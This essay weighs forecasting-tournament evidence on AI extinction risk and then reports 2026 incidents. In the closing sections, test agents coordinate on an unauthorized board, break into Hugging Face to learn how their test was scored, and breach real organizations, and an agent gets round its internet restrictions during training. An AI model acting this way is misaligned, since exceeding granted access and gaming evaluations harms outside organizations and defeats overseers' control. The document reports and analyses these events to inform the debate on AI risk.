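The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, usually political or economic, up to about two years ahead. The others were experts, many of them on particular dangers such as AI or nuclear war. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could earn money both for being accurate and for persuading others.

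Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so the organizers used a substitute for distant dates. Each participant also predicted what the others would say, and scored better for getting that right. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these median probabilities:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
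| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. So the superforecasters were less worried than the experts even when both groups assumed the same date for AGI.

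Scott Alexander had put the risk at 33%. In *The Extinction Tournament*, his Astral Codex Ten post on the results, he admits that the gap between his estimate and the tournament's is awkward, and asks whether he should lower his, since such tournaments seem trustworthy.

The experts' 3% is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe, and is probably too high. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out.

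A separate survey of the public produced a more worrying result. When the institute asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude, enough to turn 3% into one in 33 million. The tournament did not test for this effect, but an employee of the institute thought it was probably weaker there, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

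Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. This would support the sceptics if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting the next eighty years, but nobody knows whether they are. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another's answers, which may only show that they belong to a small community and talk to each other often.

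Both groups would still have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing catastrophes. That choice can make sense even at a risk of 0.38%, or about one in 260. A risk of just one in 8,000 would justify a $1 billion precaution that cut it by a tenth.

### How the short-term questions turned out

By mid-2025 the organizers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on particular tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

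| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models would raise all four scores together, so multiplying the odds from each result repeats the mistake that Nate Silver may have made about Trump. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by less than 4 to 1.

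The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have been right about AI but wrong about carbon capture.

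Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. For the same reason, predicting no change would be correct about human extinction every time until extinction happened.

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views deserved more trust, but accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The next batch resolves in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts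 9%.

The institute now runs a larger panel. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent results suggest the median expert is again substantially underestimating progress. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the expert panel gives a median 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition is demanding, because the AI must outperform a very good professional in every job that is mainly not physical. At least on this question, the superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts do.

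These errors count against sceptics who relied on AI being far away, but they are much weaker evidence for MIRI's conclusion. A superforecaster who learned in 2022 that AGI would certainly arrive by 2070 would typically have put the risk of AI destroying humanity at only 1%.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

Neither group in the tournament persuaded the other. Alexander suggested that some participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who strongly disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

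Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

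Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side does not seem to explain their disagreement. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI in that period at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

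They did disagree about long arguments. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and three of them named this as their main disagreement with the other side. Some in the concerned group answered that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. One of them called the two views "default-success" and "default-failure". Soares raised the same problem with Carlsmith, and the two groups did not resolve it in eight weeks of discussion. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would live safely beside something cleverer than themselves.

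Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They and the organizers collected about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. The most useful question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could devise ways to replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant 25%. If a group did find this, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

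Answering even this question would probably leave the two sides far apart. One typical pair started 22.7 percentage points apart, and their expected gap after learning the answer was still about 21.5 points. If AI turned out to have these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned person would become much more worried.

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the ones that would change each group's estimate most were about the views of people on its own side. Sceptics would learn most if superforecasters became worried, and the concerned group would learn most if well-known alignment researchers became less worried. The median sceptic would not change her estimate at all if those researchers became less worried. This may be sensible if you think the people whose reasoning you trust will notice whatever matters. But both groups are also taking Cegłowski's outside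 view, because they are looking at who is speaking.

Rosenberg and colleagues wonder how much of the disagreement comes from worldviews that people find hard to put into words. If much of it does, that would support the post-rationalists' description of how people think, but it would not show that those worldviews are reliable, since the two groups hold opposite ones.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, give a less flattering explanation of the tournament's results. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon check their forecasts and embarrass them. That may be true, but you would also expect this pattern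 from someone who believes MIRI's argument, in which the danger comes from systems that do not exist yet.

### Whether AI would understand what people want

Some rationalist warnings were about a machine that does what people say rather than what they mean. In the 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky imagined a machine that is asked to get your mother out of a burning building and fulfils the literal wish by blowing up the building, which moves her out of it. He argued that a wish depends on far more conditions than anyone could list.

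Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, returned to this in a 2023 LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He pointed out that GPT-4 could tell a good rescue from a terrible one about as well as most people can. Developers now had a program that seemed to apply all the conditions for a good rescue, even though nobody had written them out. Barnett concluded that one problem MIRI had stressed was turning out to be easier than MIRI had expected, and that it should say so.

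Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the problem. He said MIRI had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand people, and that the difficulty was always making it care about what it understood. Barnett answered that he had not accused MIRI of predicting stupid machines. He was claiming that developers could now use the program's understanding as a description of what they want, before anyone had built something dangerous.

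Yudkowsky has a good case on the history, since rationalists had been saying for years that a machine could know what people meant and not care. But Barnett's point still holds that if the difficulty of describing human wishes was ever one of the reasons to expect disaster, there is now less reason to expect it. The popularity of the burning building example suggests that this difficulty was one of the reasons.

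The 2007 essay gave no probability or date, so each side can honestly remember a different prediction. Other cases are clearer. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) reports that around 1999 Yudkowsky, then about twenty, expected nanotechnology to arrive by about 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. That was a bad miss, but a list of someone's misses doesn't show how accurate they are unless it also includes their successes. Sceptics can choose which old predictions to mention, and so can rationalists when they bring up Fermi and the Wright brothers.

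### Rao's prediction

The most important sceptical prediction is Rao's, from 2022, that a system trained on internet text would have at best a kind of dream.

Rao gave no date or test, so nobody can score him as precisely as the superforecasters. But a reader who trusted his essay would not have expected text-trained models to organize themselves and carry out long plans against a real company's defences, and Rao now accepts that the agents planned. His claim about training on text alone may still hold, because these models were also trained by trial and error, but it no longer supports the reassurance he drew from it.

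Rao's suspicion that thinking soon reaches its limits matters more to the doom argument. It has not been proven wrong, but without a cut-off it is hard to see how it could be.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made a more accurate forecast. So far, 2026 looks a lot like the long middle period they expected, in which AI sometimes resists control but cannot take over the world.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

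Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and it then moved to contain them.

METR published its own account the same month, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

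More than one company had this problem. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

One question in the 2023 study was whether developers would, by 2030, try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems after it showed "power-seeking behavior". The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%. Qualifying behaviour includes hacking without being told to and getting around developers' attempts to restrict the system. The agents' conduct seems to qualify, but a strict judge of the forecast might not count containing them and pausing work as disabling a system.

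If the event counts, the concerned group was much closer to the truth, but the forecasts also show that it would settle little. The median sceptic had said that such an event would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% instead of 0.12%, and the median concerned participant had said 30% instead of about 18%.

The break-in does not answer the question about METR, which depends on whether AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The agents showed a relevant ability by breaking into a company, but OpenAI contained them.

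### Which steps this evidence reaches

The test results support step 1 of the doom argument, that the AI companies are likely to succeed within two decades. They also give some support to step 2's claim that progress will not stop at the human level, since an Olympiad gold medal is well beyond most people. They do not show that an AI can surpass people in everything, or that it would do so soon after matching them.

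The break-in is most relevant to step 3, the claim that a superintelligence would pursue goals and work around obstacles. MIRI predicted in 2025 that AI would become more tenacious as it got better at long tasks, and these agents treated a company's defences as part of the task. But METR's account of their motive, a drive to do well on the test, does not require them to have cared about anything after the test, let alone to have wanted to shape the distant future.

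The attack by OpenAI's agents on another company weakly supports step 4. OpenAI presumably did not want the attack, so its training had not given the agents quite the goals it intended. The agents could probably have explained that the attack was wrong, which fits Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing that something is wrong and caring about it. Grace would point out, though, that goals bad enough to cause a break-in may still be far from bad enough to kill everyone.

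How much the incident should change someone's mind depends on which views she is comparing. It was much more likely if MIRI was right than if Rao's 2022 view was right. It was about as likely on MIRI's view as on Barnett and colleagues', since both groups expected AI to misbehave before it was powerful enough to take over. The two groups disagree about whether fixing these early failures will teach developers enough to handle later ones, and the incident doesn't help answer that question.

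Events up to 2026 have not tested step 5, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy humanity, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. Human survival to 2026 is no evidence against the argument, because hardly anyone predicted extinction by then. Even the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2030 at only 0.02%, so surviving until then will be almost no evidence about whether humanity will survive to 2100.

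### Arguments and incidents

According to step 6, governments can still stop the development of superintelligence. No government has done so, but the companies slowed down for a while in 2026, and the cause of that slowdown matters.

The timing suggests that the incidents prompted the pauses. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

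Then on September 20 another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other uses that involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

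Twenty years of essays had not led to a comparable pause. The companies behaved like the sceptics in the 2023 study, who were not much moved by theory but said that real demonstrations would change their views.

Arguments still had an effect, because they shaped how people responded to the incidents. METR was already studying whether AI could evade control, and OpenAI had already written down which abilities it would treat as critical. Without that preparation, a company might have fixed the security holes and carried on, roughly as an ordinary software firm would after a break-in. Arguments may also have influenced governments earlier. In 2023, three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates because officials and the public had started to take AI risk seriously, although GPT-4 had just been released and contributed to that change.

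The US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. On September 29, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes it as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

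If institutions mostly respond to incidents, their safety depends on small failures coming before large ones, as they did in 2026. But the lesson from July did not last long. OpenAI restarted its largest training run about six weeks after the break-in, and less than a month later had to announce a wider pause.
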